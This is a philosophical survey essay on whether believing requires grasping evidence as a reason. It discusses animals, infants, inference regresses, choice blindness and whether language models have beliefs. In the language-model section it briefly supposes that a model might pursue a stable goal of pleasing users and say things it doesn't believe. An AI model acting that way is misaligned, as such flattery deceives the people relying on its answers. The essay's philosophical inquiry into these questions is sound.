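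Neither reason is conclusive. People sometimes avoid unwelcome evidence even when it wouldn't change their minds, as when a novelist refuses to read hostile reviews because they would upset her. And therapy might work by giving patients a new ability rather than by drawing on one they already had. Together, though, the two reasons make it plausible that many patients could respond to evidence before treatment.

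Grace Helton reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in "If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It" (2020). As Flores presents the argument, anyone who has a belief ought to revise it when the evidence goes against it. People can't be obliged to do what they can't do, so anyone who has a belief is able to revise it.

Bykvist and Hattiangadi used the same principle in the opposite direction, arguing that there is no such norm because nobody can satisfy it. Someone could similarly object to Helton that a patient with an unshakeable delusion can't revise it, and so has no obligation to, but still believes it. Her argument also makes it harder to attribute beliefs to animals. If oughts apply only to those whom we can properly praise or blame, as Flores thinks, and every believer is under an ought, then dogs have no beliefs. Flores avoids this conclusion by rejecting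 Helton's first step. She thinks a belief can be open to assessment without its holder being under any obligation.

### Is an unused capacity enough?

Many ordinary beliefs never face contrary evidence. You may have heard as a child that your grandmother was born in Leeds and never come across a reason to doubt it. It would be absurd to deny that you believe it just because you have never had to reconsider it, so it makes sense for a test of belief to require the capacity to revise a belief rather than a record of having done so. We have good grounds for crediting you with that capacity, because you revise other beliefs of the same sort.

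A man who has met plenty of contrary evidence for thirty years and never changed his mind is a harder case. A wine glass packed in foam is fragile even if nobody ever unpacks it, but we know this because other wine glasses break. We may have no comparable evidence that the man has the capacity to respond to contrary evidence, and anyone can protect the claim that he does by adding another mask. Flores accepts that it can be hard to tell from outside, but she thinks there is a fact of the matter, which psychology can help discover.

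Flores also needs to stop imaginings from counting as beliefs whose responsiveness to evidence is merely masked. She suggests that the barrier between an imagining and the evidence may be part of what makes it an imagining, so removing the barrier would make it something else. Suppose a brain injury leaves one patient with a conviction that no evidence could ever change. Another patient says and does all the same things, but therapy could help him. On her view, only the second patient has a belief. Flores accepts this result, because calling the first patient's conviction a belief would suggest that someone could reason him out of it. She also leaves open a milder view, on which responding to evidence is typical of beliefs but not required of all of them.

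The requirement isn't trivial, since caterpillars fail it. But it makes the difference between believing and not believing depend on something that may never show in what a person says or does. Shah and Velleman instead require that evidence has actually had some influence on the state. That is easier to check, though it may exclude a conviction produced by wishful thinking alone, even if its holder could have given it up.

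### Bound by a norm, or only measured by it?

The law of refraction isn't a standard for the kingfisher's dive, because the kingfisher can't break it, whereas a dog can fail to respond to evidence. If the dog is too excited to notice the yowl from the maple, something has gone wrong in how it tracks the cat. On Flores's view, it has failed by a standard set by its own capacity. The norm therefore does more than describe the dog's behavior.

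Whether the dog is *bound* by the norm is a separate question. People often get angry or disappointed with each other for ignoring evidence, and Flores thinks such reactions are inappropriate towards animals. She notes that philosophers who try to explain when these reactions are appropriate require more than the capacity she describes. Conor McHugh, for example, requires that the person recognise reasons often enough and act on them.

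Shah and Velleman draw a similar distinction. When we hold an adult's belief to the standard of truth, we are usually applying a standard that she applies to herself, and they regard this as a way of respecting her as a rational agent. When a subject's cognitive systems regulate its beliefs automatically, we have at most an "as if" exercise of agency to respect.

McDowell could say that this supports his view, because the dog is open to assessment without being answerable for anything. But the dog could be wrong about the oak without being answerable. It only had to be in a state that evidence could change and that is correct only if the cat is there. If recognising reasons is needed only for being responsible for a belief, the grasp requirement holds for responsibility, and its defenders still need an argument that it holds for belief.

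## Views on which belief is not made up of norms

Shah and Velleman allow that psychologists can explain a dog's behavior by its beliefs while leaving out the normative part of the concept of belief. Other philosophers think belief has no normative part, and so reject the constitutive premise, which says that norms are part of what makes a state a belief. They still agree that beliefs are true or false, and that people often ought to be careful about what they believe.

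### Papineau on where the "oughts" come from

David Papineau accepts that there are many truths about how people ought to form beliefs. He denies that belief has a special "ought" of its own. His argument, in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), goes roughly like this:

1. We can explain what makes a belief true without mentioning how anyone ought to think. Truth is then an ordinary property, like the speed of a car.
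2. People value having true beliefs about many things, either for moral reasons or because they want them.
3. Someone who values an end ought to take the means to it. If you want a fast car, you ought to tune it, and if you want true beliefs, you ought to form them in reliable ways.
4. These "oughts" account for all the norms of judgement that concern truth, so we have no need for others that are built into belief.

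The first premise requires a good account of what beliefs are about that doesn't use norms. Papineau favours a particular one, but in this paper he mainly argues that if any such account is right, the norms of judgement are easy to explain.

Papineau supports the last step with the example of an elderly man who avoids evidence about how likely he is to get cancer because it would upset him. Papineau thinks the man does nothing wrong if he couldn't do anything with the information. If norms of evidence were part of the man's belief that he is probably safe, he would have at least some reason to look at the evidence, even if his peace of mind mattered more.

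A defender of constitutive norms can insist that the man breaks a special norm of belief, and Papineau admits that his example won't persuade such a defender. In *There Are No Norms of Belief* (Papineau 2013), he discusses a similar man and asks how serious the breach would have to be to outweigh the distress the man avoids. The question seems to have no sensible answer, which makes it doubtful that the supposed norm bears on what the man ought to do.

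However, the man avoids new evidence and doesn't ignore any that he has, so he could obey a norm that only required people to fit their beliefs to the evidence they already have. Papineau is willing to grant that people can't help respecting that norm, and his explanation is biological. Beliefs help us choose actions that will get us what we want, and they would do this badly if they followed our wishes. But he denies that we always ought to do what we evolved to do. For example, we can't help blinking when something flies at our eye, even if we would win a bet by keeping it open.

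Words like "unjustified" seem to criticise a belief whether or not anyone cares about its truth. Papineau compares them to a chess player's words for good and bad moves. Moving your queen may be your best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to move it if you don't care about winning and your opponent would be badly upset by losing.

The third premise needs more explanation than Papineau once thought. He used to hold that if you want your car to go fast and it needs a tune, it follows that you ought to tune it. The philosopher John Broome persuaded him that this doesn't follow, and that the "ought" connecting ends with means still has to be explained. An opponent could say that anything with desires is already subject to this "ought", so norms were in the mind from the start. Papineau answers that every philosopher has to explain this "ought", and that it applies to cars as much as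 to beliefs. That seems right, but it means he has argued only against norms peculiar to belief, not against all norms of thought.

Papineau agrees with Davidson that probably no animal has the idea of a true belief. He concludes that animals can't set out to believe what is true, but he doesn't conclude that they lack beliefs. Human adults often don't set out to do this either. Psychologists have found that people regularly break elementary rules of logic and probability. Papineau suggests that we form most of our beliefs by quick, unreliable methods, but can deliberately switch to better ones when it matters, as when sending someone to the moon.

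He treats speech differently. He accepts that an utterance counts as an assertion partly because of a rule that one should say only what is true. For this, speakers only need to accept the rule, just as a society can have a rule against splitting infinitives even if the rule is a bad one. So he can agree with Brandom that claiming depends on norms while denying that believing does.

### The regress of Glüer and Wikforss

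Papineau agrees with Glüer and Wikforss that nobody could apply the truth norm directly, but he thinks it can still guide people through rules about evidence, such as "believe it only if your informants are experts". Steglich-Petersen (2012), in *The No Guidance Argument*, replies that Glüer and Wikforss think too narrowly about how a norm can influence behaviour. But Glüer and Wikforss have a second argument, which is also a problem for rules about evidence.

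Swindlehurst, in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, sets it out in detail. When you walk down a corridor, you put one foot in front of the other, but you aren't following a rule to do so. Glüer and Wikforss therefore say that a rule guides you only if it is part of what motivates you, consciously or not. Suppose Nadia follows the rule "Believe what your evidence supports" and comes to believe that it is raining. Her motivation would have to go something like this:

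1. Nadia wants to believe whatever the rule tells her to believe.
2. She believes that the rule tells her to believe that it is raining.
3. So she wants to believe that it is raining.

The second step is itself a belief. If a rule has to guide every belief, Nadia also needs a motive for *that* belief, which means she must believe that the rule tells her to have it. This further belief requires another in the same way, and so on without end, so she never forms her belief about the rain. Glüer and Wikforss conclude that people must form some beliefs without following a rule, in which case rule-following can't be part of what makes a state a belief.

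The regress stops if a rule can guide Nadia without being part of her motivation. But then we need another way to distinguish following a rule from merely conforming to it, as people do in the corridor. In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), Glüer and Wikforss call this the "dilemma of regress and idleness", because the rule either leads to a regress or explains nothing.

Swindlehurst thinks the regress never starts. We follow a signpost because we have been trained to, as part of an established custom, and we don't need a second rule for interpreting it. Nadia's training could likewise lead her to the belief in step 2 without a further rule. This argument draws on McDowell, who takes Wittgenstein's remark that he follows a rule "blindly" to mean that he follows it without interpreting it. That is plausible for signposts. But if training is enough to produce the belief in step 2, Swindlehurst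 needs to explain why it couldn't have produced the belief about the rain directly, without Nadia's accepting any rule. He also needs to explain why a dog's training isn't enough. If the answer is that dogs have no customs, Brandom's problem of how the first customs began arises again.

The regress affects only those who say that norms must *guide* belief. One could instead say that norms merely apply to every belief, as they do on Shah and Velleman's view of toddlers. Papineau replies, much like Rosen, that a norm could apply to every belief without being part of what belief is. He imagines a community of "schmelievers", who are just like us except that they have no general norm of truth. Perception prompts states in them that track the facts and guide action. Even if we refuse to call these states beliefs, it is hard to see what a psychologist would miss by treating them as beliefs.

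Glüer and Wikforss agree that a belief must be correct or incorrect, but deny that this makes belief normative. To call the dog's belief about the oak incorrect may just be to call it false. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, also distinguishes two claims. One is that norms give a state its content, as Brandom holds, and the other is that a state is subject to norms because of the content it already has. Refuting the first claim would not refute the second.

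### What a belief would be instead

One view that doesn't appeal to norms goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who compared a belief to a map by which we steer. On this view, the dog has an inner map of the garden with the cat marked at the oak, so it runs to the oak. Moving the cat to the maple on this map also changes the cat's distance from everything else on it. Fodor thinks beliefs are more like sentences, which are better suited to thoughts such as "the cat is in neither tree". On either view, the dog is wrong if its map or inner sentence puts the cat in the wrong place.

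We still need to know what makes it a map of *this* garden, since another might have the same layout. Fodor appeals to causes. Zebras make you think "zebra", but so does a cleverly painted mule. The mule has this effect only because zebras do, and the reverse isn't true, so the thought is about zebras and is false of the mule.

Millikan and Papineau appeal to biological function. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain why with the example of a state in a frog that is usually triggered by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if its function is to detect flies, it is wrong when a bee triggers it, even if the frog grasps no norm. Papineau holds that the function of beliefs is to help satisfy desires. The dog wants to catch the cat, and its belief sends it to the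 oak. It will get what it wants only if the cat is there, so the belief is true only if the cat is there.

It can be hard to say which function a state has. The philosopher Karen Neander discusses a state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving things. Natural selection favoured this response because such things were often flies. Neander takes the state to represent small, dark, moving things, so a toad that snaps at a moving pellet has represented it correctly and is merely unlucky. If the state instead represents food, the toad is mistaken.

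Supporters of this approach also disagree about whether functions are norms. Millikan thinks they are, but Papineau, like Flores, denies that functions imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react like someone who believes it. You would go to the fridge if you wanted a beer, infer that there is beer in the kitchen, and feel surprised to find none. The account doesn't depend on what is inside the believer. An octopus or a visitor from space could have the same dispositions with a very different brain.

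Dennett also goes by behaviour, since he attributes beliefs to a system wherever doing so helps to predict what it does. His simplest example is a thermostat, which he credits with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Little connects these beliefs with rooms in particular, because if we attached the same device to a water tank, we would say it had beliefs about the water. If we gave it more senses and more ways of acting, fewer interpretations would fit, but Dennett doesn't think real belief would suddenly begin at any point.

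Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use a version of this view that may rule out beliefs in thermostats. They compare an explanation with its rivals by how accurate it is, how many different situations it covers and how easy it is to use. "It wants to reach the ground" is a bad explanation of why an apple falls, because the theory of gravity predicts much more. A thermostat's wiring is so simple that attributing beliefs to the thermostat doesn't make it easier to predict. Beliefs and desires do help explain when a friend will buy coffee, because nobody could use atomic physics to predict that.

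### Norms in the interpreter's method

Interpreters still rely on norms, because they have to assume that whatever they are interpreting is roughly rational. Knowing that your friend wants coffee and thinks the café sells it helps you predict what she will do only if she tends to do what will get her what she wants. Dennett explicitly tells interpreters to work out what a thing *ought* to believe, given its situation and purposes, and then to predict that it will act accordingly.

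This partly agrees with the normative view. If a creature has the beliefs that the best interpretation assigns to it, and that interpretation presents the creature as mostly reasonable, then standards of good reasoning help determine what it believes. Papineau counts Davidson among his opponents for this reason.

But an interpreter can use a standard without holding that anyone is obliged to meet it. People predict a chess program by working out its best move, without thinking it has a duty to make that move. The dog also only has to behave reasonably enough for the interpretation to work, which it can do without knowing anything about reasons. An interpretive account can therefore accept a mild version of the constitutive premise without accepting the binding premise, which requires the believer to grasp the norms.

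### What follows for animals and language models

On all these accounts, animals could have beliefs without grasping evidence as a reason. Papineau says that his account applies to animals and infants without difficulty, and Lederman and Mahowald note that, according to many theories, even spiders and fish have beliefs.

Language models are a harder case. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider inner representations and dispositions to act separately, because nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two. They argue that models have representations because they have inner states that carry information about the world and influence their output, and some of these states are arranged like the things they stand for, as points on a map are arranged like the places they mark. For example, researchers have found a record of the board inside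 a model trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello.

Goldstein and Levinstein also think that training can give these states functions, because it keeps settings that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps useful traits. Unlike evolution, training doesn't work on random mutations, but they see no reason why this difference should matter.

A more serious worry is that the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, not for getting the world right. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world is a good way to predict what people write about it. The reply is reasonable, since a frog's fly detector also evolved as a means to an end, which was eating. But where people keep repeating a falsehood, a model predicts their text better by repeating it too. Its state might then represent what people say, just as the toad's might represent small, dark, moving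 things rather than food. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal that later training helps to settle what the state represents, because it rewards answers partly for factual accuracy.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the right dispositions to act. They don't think it matters much that many models only produce text, because a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs. Models that work as coding agents also make plans, run tests and try something else when a plan fails, and it is easy to describe this behavior in terms of what they believe about the code. The fact that users set these agents' goals doesn't seem decisive against belief, since an employee who works on someone else's project still has beliefs about it. Nor does it seem decisive that each session may begin with no memory of the last, since developers can give an agent stored notes.

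They think the most serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so one agent wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

Schwitzgebel's account also gives a mixed result. In 2023, attempts to persuade OpenAI's GPT-4 that Nice was the capital of France failed, but its answers about cobalt's position in the periodic table were much less stable. Schwitzgebel suggested that it might have something like a belief about Paris and none about cobalt. He writes this as "belief*" because the full human pattern includes experiences such as feeling surprised, and he expects people to drop the asterisk.

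Lederman and Mahowald use newly coined names to challenge a view they first defend, that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on meaning without having beliefs. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because someone wrote the original. A model's new sentences might get their meaning from human writing in a similar way. But when they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts about them, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. A model could also draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist until it drew them.

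On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. When a language model introduces a name for Robespierre at a user's request, Lederman and Mahowald think the reference does not depend on the user's intention, because the name would still refer to Robespierre if a machine had produced the request at random. They also think it is not enough that readers can make sense of the name, because readers can also make sense of words that the wind happens to trace in sand. If the model itself has intentions, along with the beliefs and desires that go with them, its own intention can explain why the name refers.

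They take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, and it can't be much more than that. They have some sympathy with the response that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone. Millière and Buckner also report the philosopher Jessica Pepp's suggestion that a model might only need a simpler ability to have a particular thing in mind.

Lederman and Mahowald's case for interpretation doesn't depend on names. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. It may also make up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard. If you suppose that the model believes this claim, that still helps you predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Attributing beliefs to the model would no longer help if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent.

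### Misfires and mistakes

A defender of the normative view can reply that these accounts explain why a state has failed in its function but not why its holder is mistaken. If a valve in your heart fails to close, it has failed in its function, but you haven't made a mistake. Likewise, the defender can say, these accounts show that the frog's detector went off at the wrong time, but not that the frog is wrong about the bee.

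Dispositional and interpretive accounts attribute beliefs to whole creatures, so they at least identify a subject that can be mistaken. But dispositions alone don't set a standard for what counts as a mistake, because Brandom's problem of too many regularities also applies to them.

One could combine the two ideas by saying that the dog has a state whose function is to keep track of the cat, and that the dog as a whole uses this state to chase, wait and search. When the cat is in the maple, the state is false and the dog fails at its own aim. That is a mistake from the dog's own point of view, unless Davidson is right that such a mistake requires the concept of truth.

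How to combine these ideas is less clear for a language model. Training shaped the network, but Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, as one possibility, that the agent with goals exists only in a single conversation. This need not rule out belief, since a frog's detector also gets its function from a history that began before that frog existed. But a mistake in a chat might belong to the network or only to the agent in that conversation, whereas the mistake of snapping at a bee clearly belongs to the frog that did it.

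## Whether reflection can be what makes a state a belief

A frog that snaps at a bee never asks itself whether it had a good reason to snap. A reflective person can ask whether she has good reasons for her beliefs, and those who hold that belief requires a grasp of evidence as a reason think this ability is part of what makes them beliefs. Some critics reply that nobody could meet this requirement, and others say that many people who plainly have beliefs don't meet it.

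Suppose Nadia believes that it has rained because she sees that the street is wet. On one view, the wet street is her reason, rather than just something that triggered the belief, because she also believes that a wet street is evidence of rain. This view leads to a regress, because she presumably bases this second belief on something too, such as the many wet streets she has seen after rain, and so must also believe that those wet streets support it. This third belief also needs a basis, so she needs a fourth, and she never gets as far as believing that it has rained.

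### Achilles and the Tortoise

The classic regress of this kind is the one in Lewis Carroll's dialogue. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise dictate a piece of geometry, which Achilles writes in his notebook:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

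The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further claim, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it down, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. That is another claim, D, which the Tortoise also accepts before asking him to write down E. Months later, Achilles is still writing down new claims.

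There was nothing wrong with the original argument. Achilles' mistake is to treat the Tortoise's refusal to draw a conclusion as if it were a missing premise. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, it still has to infer Z from them, and adding another premise doesn't replace that inference. Similarly, if Nadia's belief that a wet street supports the conclusion that it has rained is just one more premise, it doesn't help her draw that conclusion.

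Her belief about support therefore raises two problems, which Boghossian (2018) calls "ingress" and "egress" in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. Ingress is the problem of how she could rationally arrive at that belief without an endless series of earlier inferences. Egress, which is Carroll's problem, is how the belief could then lead her to the conclusion without a further inference.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

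The philosopher Paul Boghossian has used such regresses to argue against other people's views, but he still thinks that inference requires something like Nadia's second belief. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of waking up, remembering that it rained last night, concluding that the streets are wet and choosing your shoes accordingly. This inference is quick and nearly effortless, but it is something you do, unlike the processing in your visual system. According to Boghossian's taking condition, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of that.

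*Reasoning and Reflection* (Boghossian 2016) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world." The content of the first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred anything. According to Boghossian, this is because the man doesn't take his having fun to show that there is suffering. The first thought is also a bad reason for the second, but that can't explain why he hasn't made an inference, because people often infer things from bad reasons.

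He also points out that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but that no ordinary person could infer it from them in one step. We can imagine a creature with that step wired in. Boghossian thinks we couldn't make this inference because we can't see, in one step, that the axioms support the theorem. But perhaps people simply lack the ability to make so long a step. If that is why they can't infer the theorem, their failure doesn't show that they need a view about support when they make shorter steps.

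The taking condition is about inference, and people don't infer everything they believe. Nadia just sees that the street is wet. But someone who agrees with Brandom that belief depends on inference could use the condition to argue for the grasp requirement:

1. Only a subject who can infer some beliefs from others has any beliefs.
2. Only a subject who can take premises to support a conclusion can infer anything.
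3. To take premises to support a conclusion is to recognise them as a reason for it.
4. So only a subject who can recognise reasons as reasons has beliefs.

Boghossian doubts that the piping plover has beliefs, but he doesn't set out this argument. Whether the argument works depends on what taking is. If taking is a belief about reasons, premise 3 is plausible but premise 2 starts the regress. So defenders of the condition have looked for something that is less than a belief but still amounts to recognising a reason.

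One proposal is that taking a premise to support a conclusion enables the inference without being one of its premises. This avoids Carroll's regress, because the list of premises no longer grows, but it doesn't explain how Nadia came to take the wet street as support for rain.

For that, Boghossian appeals to intuition. In the simplest cases, it just strikes you that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. You don't infer this, so you don't need to take anything else to support it. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, accept that an intuition might justify a step without needing a justification of its own. But they say that you would still need the concept of support to have the intuition, which seems demanding for children and animals, and that it is still unclear how the intuition leads you to the conclusion. Intuition also seems unlikely to cover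 every case. A detective who takes the fingerprints on a weapon to show that the butler did it, for example, seems to have worked this out from what she knows about fingerprints. Boghossian can say that she derived it from simpler cases of taking, but then he has to explain how she applied them to this weapon and this butler without a further inference.

His other suggestion is that taking can guide people tacitly. When you get a new phone, you learn the steps for unlocking it and follow them deliberately. After a few weeks, you unlock it while thinking about something else. You still grasp the steps, because you try to recall them if the phone doesn't respond. A tennis player may likewise intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. The intention controls her stroke, but she doesn't have to reason that the ball is coming to her left and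 that she should therefore hit a backhand.

The tennis player example is a good answer to Carroll's regress because it shows that a general, conditional state of mind can guide someone without an extra inference. But a sheepdog can also be ready to go left at one whistle and right at another. If this is all that guidance involves, then taking no longer distinguishes people from dogs.

### If taking is a skill

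Suppose Nadia's taking the wet street to support the conclusion that it has rained consists only in how she responds to wet streets. She concludes that it has rained unless she remembers that street cleaners have been by, and it never occurs to her to draw unrelated conclusions, such as that it is Tuesday. This skill requires no additional thought about reasons, so neither regress starts. But it may not amount to recognising a reason *as* a reason.

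McHugh and Way distinguish taking one thing to support another, which requires representing it as support, from merely treating it as support. A cat that keeps away from the edge of a high shelf treats the edge as dangerous, but it needn't think about danger. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* says that people may treat their premises as supporting their conclusions only in the trivial sense that they infer the conclusions from the premises. In that sense, the gazelle at the waterhole treats the rustle in the bushes as a reason to think it is unsafe to drink. If this is all that grasping a reason involves, the grasp requirement becomes a requirement of evidence-responsiveness, which Flores accepts and many animals meet.

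In a reply to Boghossian, Crispin Wright (2012) concludes that we should drop the taking condition. Several accounts of inference don't require it, and *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes two. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that a step is an inference if the mind has a formal rule for it built in, whether or not the thinker has any view about the rule. Cameron Buckner wants an account that includes infants and animals. He describes lions that don't normally hunt giraffes because a giraffe's kick is dangerous. These lions have learned to attack a giraffe when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. On his view, a lioness makes an inference when she judges that the giraffe in front of her is like those that were safe to attack.

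Grasping evidence as a reason may also take a form between a skill and a thought about reasons. Shea looks for this in metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, which he thinks is less than intellectual reflection but more than simply moving from one belief to another. An example is feeling unsure of a name you have just come up with. If such a feeling is enough, the grasp requirement still excludes some creatures, but it no longer seems that only speakers could meet it.

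Boghossian wants more because, he says, the kind of inference that matters in the theory of knowledge is one for which we can hold a person responsible. We don't blame people for digesting badly, but we do blame them for jumping to conclusions, and he thinks this blame makes sense only if inferring is an action they control. He excludes animals because he doubts that they could have done otherwise, and machines because we hold their makers or users responsible instead. This may be a good account of responsible inference, but he says that he is stipulating which kind of inference interests him. Premise 1 of the argument for the grasp requirement is much less plausible if "infer" means "infer in a way for which one is responsible".

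### Kornblith's case against reflection

Hilary Kornblith thinks that other philosophers expect far too much of reflection. In one of his examples, Ben plans to drive home by turning left on Main Street, finds the road blocked by construction, and stops believing that he can get home that way. Kornblith thinks this change of mind can be rational even if Ben doesn't think about his own beliefs or his desire for them to be consistent. He says much the same of the plover when it learns that a particular walker is harmless. Boghossian replies that the plover may just have a slightly more complicated wired-in rule than the frog, and that breathing also adjusts to information, namely the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. But breathing doesn't depend on remembering which individual did what, as the plover's response does. Boghossian may be right that such memory isn't enough for reasoning, but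 because of this difference, his comparison is a poor reason to deny that the plover has beliefs.

Tweedt (2015), in *Hilary Kornblith, On Reflection*, finds two main arguments in Kornblith's 2012 book. One is that people turn to reflection because their ordinary beliefs may be wrong or badly supported, but their beliefs about those beliefs may be too, so if the remedy is always more reflection, it never ends. Kornblith adds that reflection relies heavily on the same quick, unconscious processes as the beliefs it is supposed to check. Reflection feels different because we look at it from the inside, as something we do, and at the other processes from the outside, as mechanisms.

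He uses the regress argument against Davidson and Brandom, among others. The regress is a problem for anyone who requires a further belief about reasons in every case. Brandom doesn't require this, because he stops the regress of rules with practical know-how.

Kornblith's other argument comes from psychology. He says studies show that reflection is often inaccurate, and that it can make people more confident in a mistaken belief without making the belief any more likely to be true. He takes a more moderate view later, in *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, where he calls reflecting on one's beliefs "a mixed bag" that sometimes improves them, sometimes makes them worse and sometimes makes no difference.

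Tweedt objects that *On Reflection* is itself an exercise in reflection. If its arguments ought to improve our opinions about our own minds, reflection must have some value. Kornblith can accept that reflection sometimes helps. He only needs to deny that it has a special power that ordinary thinking lacks.

### Giving reasons for a choice one didn't make

A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and his colleagues seems to show how badly people can misreport their reasons. In each of fifteen rounds, participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces in photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three rounds, however, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, reports that people missed 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87 per cent. Many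 gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. When they heard a description of the procedure, most were also confident that they would have noticed such a trick.

Psychologists call this effect choice blindness, and they have found similar effects with tastes, smells, sounds and political opinions. But a participant who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two computer experiments that tested this. In the first, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs, and each later explained 16 choices, 8 of which the program had reversed. When choosing, they had to pick the photograph they thought had the higher rating in a competition, so they were giving reasons for a belief as well as a preference.

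Participants pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants identified most of the swaps they had not reported, and only 7 per cent went unreported both times. The first swap is the fairest comparison with the older experiment, because people had no reason yet to be suspicious. Only 10 of the 41 reported it at the time, but 31 identified it afterwards.

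Some of them may have worked out afterwards that they would never have picked a certain photograph. But 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the changes before anyone told them about the trick. Their pupils also widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when they said nothing, although this could reflect surprise they weren't aware of.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as Johansson had, with 23 people. They reported 60 per cent of the swaps at the time, but did not report 26 per cent either then or afterwards. So some real blindness probably remains when the pictures are hard to tell apart, though the original figure of 87 per cent almost certainly exaggerates it. A card trick may also be more convincing than a computer, since people don't expect a photograph to change in someone's hand.

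The retest still supports part of Kornblith's case. Ten people in the first experiment never reported a swap at the time, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choices they hadn't made. Most of the ten had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the early swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway. People can evidently produce plausible reasons whether or not those reasons influenced them. Bill's remark about what he heard on the radio is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that he responded to the news as a reason. The same caution applies to the reasons language models generate.

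Belief could still require reflection. People who are bad at reporting their reasons are bad at one part of reflecting, but they may still be able to reflect. The participants also had nobody to argue with, and reflection may work better in conversation than in a laboratory. Nadia, for example, might have gone on trusting the wet street as evidence if Tom hadn't mentioned the cleaners. Kornblith's psychological argument counts most strongly against the idea that reflection gives people reliable control over what they believe.

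### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Children are a problem for any requirement of reflection. Boghossian describes two children playing hide and seek. Jack sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree and thinks that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another one. Boghossian counts this as inference. He conjectures, though he says he doesn't know the research, that children acquire a general notion of one thing following from another at about three or four, along with the distinction between appearance and reality. Adults already tell children of that age not to jump to conclusions.

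Even if the conjecture is right, it leaves out younger children. A one-year-old watches her father put a toy under a cloth, and pulls the cloth away to get it. A woman with a severe cognitive disability has never learned to speak, but she goes to the front door when she hears her brother's car. We would naturally say that the child thinks the toy is under the cloth and that the woman thinks her brother has arrived. If belief requires the ability to recognise evidence as a reason, both statements may well be false. Tumulty raises this worry about McDowell and thinks it applies to Davidson too. She stresses that she is discussing what minds people have, not what we owe them, which doesn't obviously depend on whether they have beliefs.

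McDowell can soften this result, because he thinks that creatures without reason can be genuinely aware of things, and so he needn't deny that a very young child has a mental life. As Tumulty explains, he would let us say that the child prefers red and yellow blocks to green ones, provided we don't take this to describe her mind in the way it would describe an adult's. But he would have to say the same about a dog, and if the grasp requirement is true, the child's state is still not a belief on his view.

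Defenders of the requirement might say that the child counts as a believer because she has the potential to reflect, since she will probably be able to tell good reasons from bad ones in a few years. But having the potential for an ability is different from having it, which is why we don't let medical students operate alone. Imagine two infants who are exactly alike today, one of whom will die before she learns to speak. Both pull away the cloth, and it would be strange if only one of them believed the toy was there.

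The appeal to potential helps even less with the woman at the door. Tumulty calls people who are on their way into the space of reasons "trainees", and considers extending the idea to people who will never get there. To apply it to the woman, we would have to describe what she could do if she had both finished her training and been the sort of person who could benefit from it. But if we can imagine her without her limits on learning, it is hard to see why we can't do the same for a dog.

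If belief requires an ability that the woman lacks, she won't have beliefs just because she belongs to a kind whose other members have that ability. Human beings are a sighted kind, for example, but a blind person doesn't see. Boyle holds that human beings are essentially rational, and a human being who can't reason is still a human being, just as a three-legged dog is still a dog. The woman's membership of this kind explains why we regard her inability to reason as a disability, whereas nobody thinks a dog is disabled because it can't reason.

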